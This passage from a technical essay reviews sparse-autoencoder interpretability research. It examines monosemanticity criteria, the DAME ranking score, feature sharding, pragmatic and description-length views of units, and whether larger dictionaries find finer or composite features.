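| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | no dead units |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | none | monosemanticity |

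Inspecting the units of A, B, C and D one by one would never reveal a unit with two meanings. A table matching concepts to units also doesn't show how many units are active at once. A dictionary could match 10,000 concepts to 10,000 units as neatly as A does and still fail the criterion about active units if 1,000 of them were active on a typical token.

The criteria don't matter equally. A dead unit wastes computation but does little other harm, because it never appears in an explanation. The many dead features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet did not make the Golden Gate Bridge feature any harder to understand. A missing concept is much worse and harder to notice. Zhang and Wang measure completeness by how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations, which has the same weakness as loss recovered, because features that nobody can interpret still count toward the score.

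### Is there an ideal number of units?

One-to-one matching requires the same number of units and concepts. With three concepts and two units, either a concept has no unit or a unit represents two concepts. With three concepts and four units, either a unit is dead or two units represent the same concept. Zhang and Wang call this the granularity problem. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes concepts and units as sets and likewise concludes that giving each concept its own unit requires at least as many units as concepts.

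Zhang and Wang write as if each layer had an ideal number of concepts, but they offer no way to find it. A dictionary might have separate features for red, green and blue, each with one meaning. That is two features too many if the list of concepts has a single entry for colour, but the right number if the list has an entry for each colour.

In discussing the limits of their work, Zhang and Wang accept that researchers could infer a real model's concepts only if the dictionary size was already close to the true number and the features were at a level of detail that people can check. Using this ideal number to settle which dictionary is correct is circular if the number is supposed to be a fact about the layer, because researchers would need to know the concepts to know that the size was right. They can avoid the circularity by first fixing a list of concepts at a chosen level of detail, as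 Zhang and Wang do in their most careful definition of monosemanticity. The criteria then become testable, but a dictionary passes or fails only relative to that list.

### Why the criteria conflict

Even with an agreed list, improving a dictionary on one criterion can make it worse on another. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows this in a toy model. Each concept present adds its own direction to the activation. These directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Suppose concepts A and B occur together on 30% of inputs and are both absent from the rest.

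| Dictionary | L0 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for A and B together | 0.3 | 0 |
| One unit for A and one for B | 0.6 | 0 |
| One unit for A only | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For the monosemantic dictionaries in the bottom two rows, L0 and error add up to 0.6, the average number of concepts present. Mencattini and colleagues prove that this holds for every monosemantic dictionary in their model. The mixed unit does better, with a total of 0.3. An SAE trained only for sparsity and accuracy therefore has a reason to merge concepts that often occur together. (If A and B really never came apart, one might doubt that they were two concepts, but the mixed unit still does better if they occasionally do.)

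These are strong simplifications, but real SAEs show a similar tension. Zhang and Wang compared 246 SAEs from SAEBench, a public benchmark, and found that those that better preserved the language model's performance tended to have lower automated interpretability scores. The rank correlation was −0.66 overall and −0.88 among the smallest dictionaries. Both measures are imperfect, but a researcher who picks the dictionary with the clearest individual features may well get one that leaves more out. This is probably the best practical reason not to use monosemanticity as the only test.

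### A ranking test for explanations

Zhang and Wang also object to how researchers usually measure monosemanticity. They imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens, but whose explanation mentions only Socrates. In a yes/no test, a language model reads the explanation and judges whether the feature fires on each test passage. If the passages come from random text, a sample of 500 tokens has a 95% chance of containing neither name. In such a sample the correct answer is always "no", and the explanation gets a perfect score even though it leaves out half of the feature's meaning.

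The fault here comes more from the sampling than from the yes/no question. Many scoring procedures deliberately include passages on which the feature fires, as Bricken and colleagues did, and enough passages about Los Angeles would expose the omission. But a yes/no answer still doesn't record how strongly the feature fires.

The alternative that Zhang and Wang propose is Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation, or DAME. For each feature, it works as follows:

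1. A language model, Mistral-7B, reads the 20 passages on which the feature fires most strongly and writes an explanation. The instructions ask for at most 15 words.
2. The researchers sort the remaining passages by how strongly the feature fires and form a high, a middle and a low group. The high and middle groups both come from the upper half.
3. Mistral receives the explanation and one passage from each group, without the activations, and ranks the three. It does this 20 times with different passages.
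4. The score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct. Random guessing would give about 17%.

To check the method, Zhang and Wang made up 80 features and wrote two explanations for each, one correct and one that swapped strong and medium firing. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80, while the yes/no methods did so for at most 22. The yes/no methods were bound to do poorly because both explanations were the same about when the feature fired. The experiment shows that DAME catches mistakes about firing strength, but not that it catches a second meaning.

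A test that scores explanations may well miss a feature with two unrelated meanings, because an explanation can list both and still be short. "Socrates or Los Angeles" is only four words long. Zhang and Wang make the same objection to automated interpretability scores: a feature with five unrelated meanings can score as high as a feature with one if the explanation lists all five. They conclude that claims of monosemanticity based only on such scores lack support. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), for instance, treats the accuracy of a language-model judge as a direct measure of monosemanticity. Zhang and Wang also acknowledge that DAME does not determine how many concepts a feature has.

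A feature with one meaning can also do badly on DAME. If it fires equally strongly on every case of its concept, nobody can tell the high passage from the middle one, and even a perfect explanation would score only about 50%. One feature with an explanation about XML tags and their attributes scored zero, although XML markup is a fairly coherent subject.

Other recent scores have different weak points. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) rates a feature by how similar its activating images are, which assumes that the model used to compare the images measures similarity correctly. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) measures how well a feature separates labelled classes, so it relies on the labels. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*,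 need neither labels nor a second model, but they assume that inputs sharing a concept also activate many of the same other features, as pictures of wings might also activate features for beaks and feathers. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) drops the assumption that a feature has one description and scores its polysemanticity separately.

Mencattini and colleagues tested which existing scores to trust. They reasoned that an SAE can be more monosemantic when it is allowed more active features or larger errors, so a sound score should improve as those limits are loosened. On one set of SAEs, the automated interpretability score moved the wrong way in 89% of comparisons. Even a perfect score might have failed this test, because their theorem is about the most monosemantic SAE possible at each level of sparsity and error, while the SAEs they compared were ordinary ones that had not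 been trained to be monosemantic.

### Do the most active features have clearer meanings?

DAME's other innovation concerns which features to test. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three features fire with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. A feature's mean dominance is the average of this share over inputs. In the median SAE, the ten features that fire most often supply 7.8% of the activation on an input, even though the dictionaries have thousands of features. In some SAEs they supply over 30%. An average score that counts every feature equally could be excellent even if the few features that appear in nearly every explanation were unclear. This is a good reason to check those features separately, whether or not one accepts the ranking test.

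Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs, sampling 20 features from each quarter of the dominance ranking. The most dominant quarter averaged 61.8%, and the rest averaged 64.1%. The dominant quarter did worse in 65.2% of the SAEs.

The gap is small, roughly one more wrong ranking in every 43 questions. Within a single SAE, the dominant quarter's score is based on only 400 answers, so chance could easily move it by that much. The difference is statistically clear only because there are so many SAEs. The gap also varies a lot between types of SAE. It was 5.9 points in BatchTopK SAEs and 5.1 points in TopK SAEs, both of which fix the number of active features. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant effect, and their dominant features scored slightly higher.

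Zhang and Wang suspect that the JumpReLU and Gated SAEs in their tests were not sparse enough. The median Gated SAE had 1,383 features active at once, more than the activation vector has dimensions. When they trained SAEs on artificial data and controlled sparsity directly, all 15 JumpReLU SAEs showed a significant deficit, but only 3 of the 15 Gated ones did. Their explanation is therefore more convincing for JumpReLU than for Gated.

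The gap remained when the team compared features that fired about equally often and when it allowed longer explanations. On six SAEs, it also remained when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Mistral as the explanation writer, the judge or both. Its average size ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points depending on the combination, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than any estimate of its size.

It is also unclear how far the effect extends. In SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 Small, dominant features scored 2.7 points higher than the rest. Most of the models in the main study were small, and the team later tested larger ones. Between 42% and 50% of the SAEs for three sizes of Qwen3 showed a deficit, no more than expected by chance, compared with 75% of those for Gemma-2-9B.

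A test on artificial data used no language-model judges. The researchers knew which concepts were present in each input, so they could measure how reliably one concept was present when a feature fired, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always). Across 210 SAEs, dominant features again did worse, by about 0.02. However, average scores were only around 0.1 in every group, so these SAEs had few clean features and the results may not hold for better SAEs.

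### Feature sharding

Redundancy is easy to miss because two features can write the same thing while firing at different times. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. Suppose an SAE has no general feature for colour, but has one that fires for colour in gendered language and another that fires for colour in some other context. Each would look specific on its own. But an explanation based on whichever one fired would leave out the other, and a person who tracked only that feature would miss most of the model's use of colour.

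SAE training does little to prevent this. If two features have the same encoder row, they fire together, and the SAE can save on sparsity by merging them into one. If they have the same decoder direction but fire at different times, merging them saves nothing. Sharding can even help an SAE look healthy, since it keeps more features in use. (It differs from feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on cases that a more specific one covers.)

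The most detailed example comes from an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". Their decoder directions are similar (cosine similarity 0.74, where 1 means identical directions), but their encoder rows are not (0.21). On a set of Wikipedia passages, one fired 316 times and the other 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

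To test whether the two features have similar effects, the researchers added each feature's direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither feature was active, such as "The organization has one clear". Both made "aim" more likely as the next word, raising its logit (the score before conversion to a probability) by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. Directions from unrelated features had a much smaller effect. The evidence is narrow because it concerns one word, which the researchers picked after exploring the model, but it shows that features with different triggers can have similar effects on the output.

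Whether this is a fault depends again on the list of concepts. English grammar puts "the" and "whose" in one class, determiners, but also distinguishes articles from possessives. If the list has "determiner" as a single concept, the dictionary has wrongly split it, but if "definite article" and "possessive" are separate concepts, the split is correct. Zhang and Wang also found one feature for "they" and another for "he" and "she", a distinction that many people would want to keep.

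Clear cases also seem uncommon. Less than 4% of the pairs with similar decoder directions met the team's conditions for possible sharding. Ordinary redundancy is more widespread, and it affects dominant features most. In the median SAE, a feature in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates, counted by decoder direction, as the average active feature. Someone who explains outputs with an SAE will therefore run into duplicates more often than a random sample of features would suggest.

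### What a defender of monosemanticity can reply

Bricken and colleagues' standard already included consistent downstream effects and coverage, which is essentially completeness. The SAE's training objective also favours few active features. A defender can fairly say that much of Zhang and Wang's list was part of the approach from the start.

The older standard is stricter in one respect, because it considers a feature's effect on the output and none of the five criteria do. Zhang and Wang say that meeting their criteria is not sufficient for causal use. Dominance doesn't measure this effect either, because it is a feature's share of the SAE's activation, and a feature with a large share could still have little influence on what the model writes.

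Bricken and colleagues set no condition against redundancy, and their comparison of typical features with neurons weighted features equally, however much of the activation each supplied. Equal weighting probably hides little in an SAE whose ten most active features supply 8% of the activation. If ten features supply over 30%, a high average could hide a serious problem, and a researcher would have to inspect those features directly to find out.

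## The view that the right units depend on the question asked

Applying Zhang and Wang's criteria requires a list of concepts, and every list stops at some level of detail. On the pragmatic view, no level is correct for every purpose, so whether a feature has one meaning depends partly on how finely the person asking wants to distinguish concepts.

Take a feature that fires on text in mathematics. Bricken and colleagues found broad features of this kind in their smaller dictionaries and features for narrower mathematical categories in larger ones, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. To a librarian who sorts documents by subject, mathematics is one concept. To a mathematician it is a loose heading for algebra, geometry, statistics and much else. Suppose the feature fires on 1,000 tokens, all of them in mathematical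 text:

| Concept the reader has in mind | Tokens that fit it | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,000 | 100% |
| Algebra | 400 | 40% |
| Linear algebra | 150 | 15% |

The feature is the same in every row. A defender of the usual test can point out that algebra and geometry are related, so the feature is not polysemantic, but relatedness comes in degrees and somebody has to decide how much is enough. Not every verdict is arbitrary, though. The neuron that fires on both academic citations and Korean text is a bad unit for nearly everyone, because it is hard to think of any purpose for which the two belong together.

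### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of the case for the pragmatic view appears in a blog post by Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team who was working on SAEs at the time. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates three claims that researchers tend to run together:

- Models represent many things as directions in activation space. Smith thinks the evidence for this is good.
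- Models represent *everything* this way. Smith considers this much more speculative.
- Each of these directions has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Smith calls this the monosemanticity assumption.

The last two together make up the strong feature hypothesis. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

Smith begins the objection to the monosemanticity assumption by questioning what makes a concept simple. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and if a model has features for both "dog" and "greyhound", it is unclear which, if either, is simpler. Smith accepts that a particular direction can be more monosemantic than a particular neuron, but doubts that the world comes divided into basic concepts for a model to copy.

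Another of Smith's examples is a program's loop counter. It has a clear job but matches nothing in the program's input or output, so a person who looked only at the inputs on which it was active would struggle to interpret it. One could reply that the counter does have a single meaning, the number of passes so far, which is obvious to anyone who has read the program. The example therefore counts against interpreting units in isolation more than against single meanings.

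Smith's study of how small language models handle relative clauses bears more directly on the pragmatic view. In "the keys that the man holds are", for example, the verb has to agree with "keys". Several dictionary features seemed to carry the noun's number, singular or plural, but over the whole dataset, the strongest activations of many of these features suggested something more specific. Following Wittgenstein, Smith holds that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which may differ from one context to another, and so does not conclude that the more specific reading is the real one. The observation is informal, without any counts, but it shows how two careful people could describe the same feature differently because they were asking different questions.

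Smith's argument against the claim that models represent everything as directions comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If a system could use knowledge only by storing it explicitly, something would have to read the stored version and know how to use it, which would require more stored knowledge, and so on without end. At some point the system must behave in the right way without consulting explicitly stored knowledge. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, may choose one move over another because a very deep search gave it a better expected result. Some variable presumably records the decision, but the reason may not be recorded anywhere in the system. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, so the example shows that such systems are possible but is little evidence of how common they are. If language models do work partly like this, a catalogue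 of features would be incomplete even if every entry were clear.

In a later review of the post, Smith wished it had been more confident and judged that the strong feature hypothesis had become much less influential. Smith thought people still found SAEs valuable, but as a way to explore a model rather than to find its true variables.

### Choosing a dictionary for a task

Leask and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers try SAE dictionaries of several sizes and keep whichever suits the task. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). After swapping features between SAEs of different sizes, and using a further SAE to break features down, they concluded that no single dictionary size produces such a set. For example, a small dictionary with one broad feature for mathematical text might be best for removing that text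 from a dataset, but a researcher studying whether a model treats algebra and geometry differently needs a dictionary that separates them.

This advice works only for tasks where success can be measured, because Leask and colleagues have no way to work out the right dictionary size in advance. They also studied only two language models, and their largest dictionary had 98,304 features, far fewer than the 34 million in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. More importantly, SAEs could fail to find canonical units even if such units exist. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they encourage other researchers to look for them by other methods. Their experiments don't establish the full pragmatic view, which holds that there are no such units.

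### Intelligible to whom?

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether understanding depends on who is trying to understand. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, propose a criterion for when a theory is intelligible. They call the criterion "essentially contextual", meaning that whether a theory meets it depends on the circumstances and can change over time. De Regt (2019), in *From Explanation to Understanding*, defines intelligibility as the value scientists attribute to the qualities that make a theory easier for them to use. Those qualities have to match the scientists' skills and background knowledge, so a theory may be intelligible to one community and not to another.

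De Regt offers a test for intelligibility, so this view does not make it a matter of taste. A theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving particles can see without an equation that squeezing it into a smaller space will raise the pressure, because the particles will hit the walls more often.

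De Regt and Dieks proposed their test for theories, but it also applies fairly naturally to dictionary features. By this test, a person understands the mathematics feature if its description lets them predict roughly where it will fire and what it will do, without running the model. A linguist might understand a feature for the genitive plural that most other people would not. "Intelligible" then means "intelligible to someone with certain skills", and a score from a language-model judge measures what is intelligible to that judge.

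In *Scientific understanding truth or dare*, de Regt argues that understanding is a skill in generating predictions, and that it requires an intelligible theory but not a true one. This is more permissive about truth than many interpretability researchers would like. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, but de Regt argues that the theory was intelligible to them and gave them some understanding, since it unified combustion, respiration and the behaviour of heated metals, and made many correct predictions. By this standard, a researcher could understand a model through features that the model doesn't have. That may be good enough for routine prediction, but it is more worrying for someone who wants to know how a model will behave in an untested situation, where a false theory is most likely to fail.

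### Whether the model has units of its own

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply the pragmatic view to neural networks. They criticise what they call the assumption of the One True Decomposition, namely that a network has a unique and natural set of parts regardless of what anyone wants to explain. When a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, researchers often treat this as a problem. Williams and colleagues reply that it is a problem only if one of the dictionaries has to be the right one.

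Williams and colleagues compare the choice of units to the choice of a level of study in biology. Someone who studies a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a single event, while someone who studies the cell treats it as a mechanism of opening and closing ion channels. Neither level is more real, and the best one depends on the researcher's goal. They would therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

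The comparison with biological levels works well for a mathematics feature that splits into algebra and geometry, because the narrow features fit inside the broad one as ion channels fit inside a neuron. It helps less when two dictionaries cut across each other. One might divide text by subject and the other by type of document, so that a feature for textbooks covers some mathematics and some history. Nobody can explain subjects as being made of document types in the way that biologists explain cells as being made of molecules. Williams and colleagues allow for explanations that cut across one another, but the example of levels does not show that such explanations are equally good.

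Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, resist part of the pragmatic view. They argue that a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. It consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation step by step, so producing the same outputs is not enough. They also require explanations to be ontic, meaning that the things an explanation mentions must exist in the model.

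Even so, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a person depends on which concepts that person already has, and on whether they want to make a crude intervention or give a safety guarantee. Their position can be read as letting researchers choose, according to their purpose, among the explanations that are faithful to the model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi formally define an explanation as faithful if the activations it gives for each layer closely match the model's. Two dictionaries can rebuild the same activation vectors equally well with different features, so they would be equally faithful under this definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique, but a researcher could not tell from matching activations alone which of the two dictionaries captured it.

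### Description length as a rival criterion

A criterion that made no mention of anyone's purposes would settle the matter. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose one: among dictionaries that are accurate enough, prefer the one that lets a person communicate the activations in the fewest bits. They imagine sending a model's activation vectors to a friend. The sender transmits the SAE's decoder once and then, for each token, says which features are active and how strongly. Over a large dataset the cost of the decoder becomes negligible. If the dictionary has D features, L0 of them are active, and each strength takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

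$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

because it takes $\log_2 D$ bits to name one feature out of D.

Suppose each active feature's strength takes 7 bits to record. A dictionary of 1,024 features with 20 active takes 20 × (7 + 10) = 340 bits. A dictionary of 65,536 features with 16 active takes 16 × (7 + 16) = 368 bits. The larger dictionary is sparser, but its message is longer because each active feature takes 16 bits to name instead of 10. It would be the better choice only if it needed 14 or fewer active features.

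For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, the formula gives about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers in the activation vector directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate feature for every possible input of 128 tokens would be as sparse as possible, with only one feature ever active, but the formula gives about 2,006 bits for it. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993, which comes from multiplying two terms that their formula adds.) The SAE gives the shortest description whichever of these two figures is used, although the comparison slightly favors it because it captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods lose nothing.

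Description length also gives a rule for when to split features. Suppose concepts A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a unit for each. Another has three units, for A alone, B alone, and the two together. Both rebuild the activations perfectly. Reporting whether a unit is on takes an average of $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits if it is on with probability p, which gives these totals:

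| Inputs with both A and B | L0, two units | L0, three units | Bits, two units | Bits, three units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Sparsity favours three units in both rows. In this example, description length favours them only when A and B occur together on at least about 2.5% of inputs, or a quarter of those that contain A.

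Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the criterion on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same error, the one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which are the units a person would probably pick. Narrower dictionaries had small fragments of digits, and wider ones had near-copies of whole digits.

The evidence from language models is less encouraging, since total information was a poor guide to interpretability in Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries. The same team had earlier found that an information measure could identify the correct number of features in synthetic data, so the idea may work best when the data has a simple structure. A short message is also not necessarily easy to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is not obviously more enlightening than the original. The bit count does not measure intelligibility, so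 Ayonrinde and colleagues add a condition, independent additivity, which requires that a person can understand each feature separately and combine the explanations.

The choice of units also depends on purpose, because somebody has to decide how much error to allow and whether to measure it in the activations or in the model's predictions. An average over all text gives rare concepts almost no weight. Reporting a concept that appears once in a million tokens takes about 0.00002 bits per token, and leaving it out would barely change the average error. But if the concept is how to make a nerve agent, a safety auditor will still want a unit for it.

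### Whether any convenient description counts

If people choose units to suit their purposes, it is unclear what stops any convenient description from counting as an explanation. Philosophers raised this worry long before anyone trained an SAE. Bas van Fraassen argued that context determines which factors are relevant to an explanation, and Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that this put no restriction on what could be relevant. De Regt answers that an explanation must also fit the evidence and be consistent. According to a review of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, just-so stories invented to fit what people already know seem able to meet both conditions. De Regt also treats the conditions as values that scientists can weigh differently, which makes them even easier to satisfy.

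Interpretability researchers can be stricter than this, because they can run a model on any input they like and change its activations at will. Their purpose determines the question and the level of detail, but not the answer. Someone who wants to filter out mathematical text can treat mathematics as one concept, but if the feature often fires on a chess column full of notation, the description is wrong even at that level. New examples are the natural way to catch a just-so story, since it already fits the examples its author has seen. If someone also claims that the model uses the feature to write proofs, they have to change the feature and see what happens to the proofs.

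Trying several dictionary sizes is likewise sound only if the researcher chooses the task and the score beforehand, then tests the selected dictionary on data that played no part in the selection. Otherwise, a researcher could train eight SAEs, read through the features of each and report the size that best fits a favourite theory.

Several different dictionaries may pass such a test, and a pragmatist can accept them all. This is a problem mainly for one plan for AI safety, in which researchers would list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. Smith thinks SAEs may be perfectly good for finding examples of worrying representations. But guaranteeing that a model has none would require a complete list, and on the pragmatic view a dictionary is complete only for a particular purpose.

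## Do larger dictionaries find finer features or build composite ones?

SAEs of different sizes usually find different features in the same activations. A larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. The narrow features may be closer to the model's underlying features, or SAE training may have made them by combining broader ones. Reading the examples that activate a narrow feature doesn't settle the question, because the feature can have one clear meaning in either case.

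### Splitting in Anthropic's dictionaries

In the best-known case, Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in their 512-feature dictionary, and it seemed to fire on every base64 token. Their 4,096-feature dictionary had three features that together covered the same text, and their 16,384-feature dictionary had many more.

Of the three features, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two promoted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature promoted digits much less. This is probably because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token is never followed by another digit. The third feature had no obvious rule until the team noticed that it responded particularly to "ICAgICAg", the base64 encoding of six spaces. Its top examples contained strings that decode to ASCII text, unlike those of the letter and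 digit features.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning would return an ideal set of "true features" with a dictionary of unlimited size. On this account, true features come in clusters of similar ones, such as the many kinds of base64, and a small dictionary approximates each cluster with fewer, less specific features. Finding the correct dictionary size would then matter less, because a small dictionary summarises a large one. The conjecture would also explain some odd features in small dictionaries, such as one that fires on every word whose first token is "P". This feature is odd because the model could get the same effect more easily from statistics about pairs of tokens, without needing to use neurons for it. But the larger dictionaries have many P features for different contexts, which the single P feature could be summarising.

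When the team linked features from different dictionaries that fired on similar tokens, the links did not form a tree, which complicates this account. Features at one dictionary size could both split and merge to form the features at the next. Either overlapping summaries or narrow features that combine broad ones might produce this pattern.

### Composite features

Leask and colleagues illustrate the rival account with colours and shapes. Suppose a model has a direction for each of three colours and three shapes, and every input is one coloured shape. An SAE could have a feature for each colour and each shape, or one for each combination. If the directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, a blue square is the point (1, 1) in the plane of "blue" and "square". A single feature pointing at it needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, while separate "blue" and "square" features need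 a total strength of 2.

| Dictionary | Features | Active per input | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes separately | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Every combination | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input perfectly, but the composites have a lower L0 and a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours them whenever the dictionary has room. Ten colours and ten shapes need only 20 separate features but 100 composites, so composites should be more common in larger dictionaries. They have this advantage even when colour and shape are completely independent, whereas the mixed unit in Mencattini and colleagues' example was advantageous because its two concepts often occurred together.

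Each composite feature appears monosemantic. The "blue square" feature fires only on blue squares and can be explained in two words. But a person who read all nine explanations would not learn that the model represents colour separately from shape, and no feature would fire for blue in general. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this problem feature composition and distinguishes it from splitting, in which an SAE has features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation.

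The composite account weakens one piece of evidence for true features. Bricken and colleagues observed that narrow features make narrower predictions. Their feature for "the" in mathematical prose promotes general words such as "denominator" and "remainder", while one for "the" in machine-learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier". But in their one-layer model, the effects of directions on the output scores roughly add up, so a feature that was just the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for machine learning would also promote machine-learning nouns.

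### What an unlimited dictionary would contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out what the standard training objective favours as the dictionary grows. If an input activates two features that point in different directions, a new feature pointing straight at the input can reconstruct it equally well with less total strength, and so a smaller penalty, as in the blue square example. With enough features, the dictionary can do this for every such input, so the best dictionary has one feature for each ray of data. A ray is a set of activation vectors that lie in the same direction from the SAE's offset and differ only in their distance from it. Features keep splitting until every ray has its own, except for inputs so close to the offset that encoding them would add more penalty than it removes in reconstruction error.

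This is a serious problem for the 2023 conjecture. A feature for one ray is about as specific as a feature can be, but a dictionary of such features would be little more than an index of the training data. If training a dictionary of unlimited size produces such an index, the result is not a set of true features in the sense Bricken and colleagues intended.

Dorrell also showed that a dictionary that optimizes the objective can't contain nested features, where one feature fires only when another is already active. A "labrador" feature would be nested in a "dog" feature, since every labrador is a dog. The SAE has to replace such a pair with features that exclude each other, either by splitting "dog" into breeds or by leaving gaps in it, which is called feature absorption. In an SAE trained on GPT-2, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs among 3,700 features and found none that were nested.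 When the same SAE processed French text, some pairs were nested. For example, a feature for French loanwords was active every time a certain grammatical feature was. The absence of nested features from an SAE is therefore poor evidence that the model has no nested concepts.

These proofs assume that each input gets the best possible feature strengths, but a real SAE has to compute them with a simple encoder. Reaching the limit of one feature per ray would also take an enormous dictionary. But a lower loss can be misleading at smaller sizes too, because adding features can reduce it without discovering anything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a data distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two.

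### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues wanted to know what real SAEs gain from size, and whether any size would give canonical units. They moved features between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304, and also used two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

Adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one can lower the reconstruction error or raise it. If the error falls, the smaller SAE was missing something. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and is now counting it twice. There are too many combinations to try, so the team used a shortcut based on the feature's decoder direction:

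- **Novel features** have a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary. Adding them usually lowers the error.
- **Reconstruction features** have a similarity above 0.7 with at least one. Adding them usually raises the error, so the team swapped them for their counterparts instead.

The researchers turned the SAE with 768 features into the one with 1,536 by adding novel features and then swapping groups of reconstruction features, and they continued in the same way up to 12,288. Both kinds of step reduced the average error. Additions necessarily raised L0, the number of active features, but swaps lowered it on average, so the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active features.

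One novel feature in the 1,536-feature dictionary fires on "make sure". The closest features in the 768-feature dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The larger SAE has a lower error than the smaller one, and the gap is wider where this feature is active (2.52 versus 3.29, a gap of 0.77) than where it is inactive (2.23 versus 2.70, a gap of 0.48). The same pattern holds on average across all 657 novel features, which make up 43% of the larger dictionary.

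This counts against the idea that a small dictionary covers the same content as a large one in less detail. The 768-feature dictionary largely omits "make sure" rather than merging it into something broader. However, stitching doesn't show that an unlimited dictionary would also be incomplete. A defender of the conjecture can say that the novel features are true features and that larger dictionaries find more of them.

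The reconstruction features are harder for that defender to explain. Some were similar to several features in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" would be to "blue" and "square". A feature that had only split off from a broader one should be similar to just that one. This suggests that some of the features are composites, but similarity between directions can't show how a feature came about. The researchers also chose the 0.7 cut-off after exploring the data, and used 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs.

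### Does "Einstein" have parts?

Leask and colleagues tested for composites more directly by training an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. This meta-SAE approximates each direction with a few "meta-features". For the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 features, they used a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-features, of which an average of four were active on each direction. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

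A feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A feature for rugby decomposed into meta-features for sports, words starting with R, and Ireland. To test whether such decompositions made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of the meta-features active on one feature and asked it to pick that feature's explanation from five options. It was right 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing.

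The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the team replaced each meta-feature's direction with the nearest direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE worked nearly as well. Leask and colleagues concluded that features in large dictionaries often combine features from smaller ones, so they are not atomic, which canonical units would have to be.

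Their results show that the directions in a large dictionary have components in common, but this doesn't establish that "Einstein" is a composite in the way that "blue square" is. Blue and square fully describe a blue square. But Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so a model that distinguishes the two men needs something more than those parts to represent Einstein. The initial E helps a little, but it doesn't capture what the model knows about him, such as his theory of relativity.

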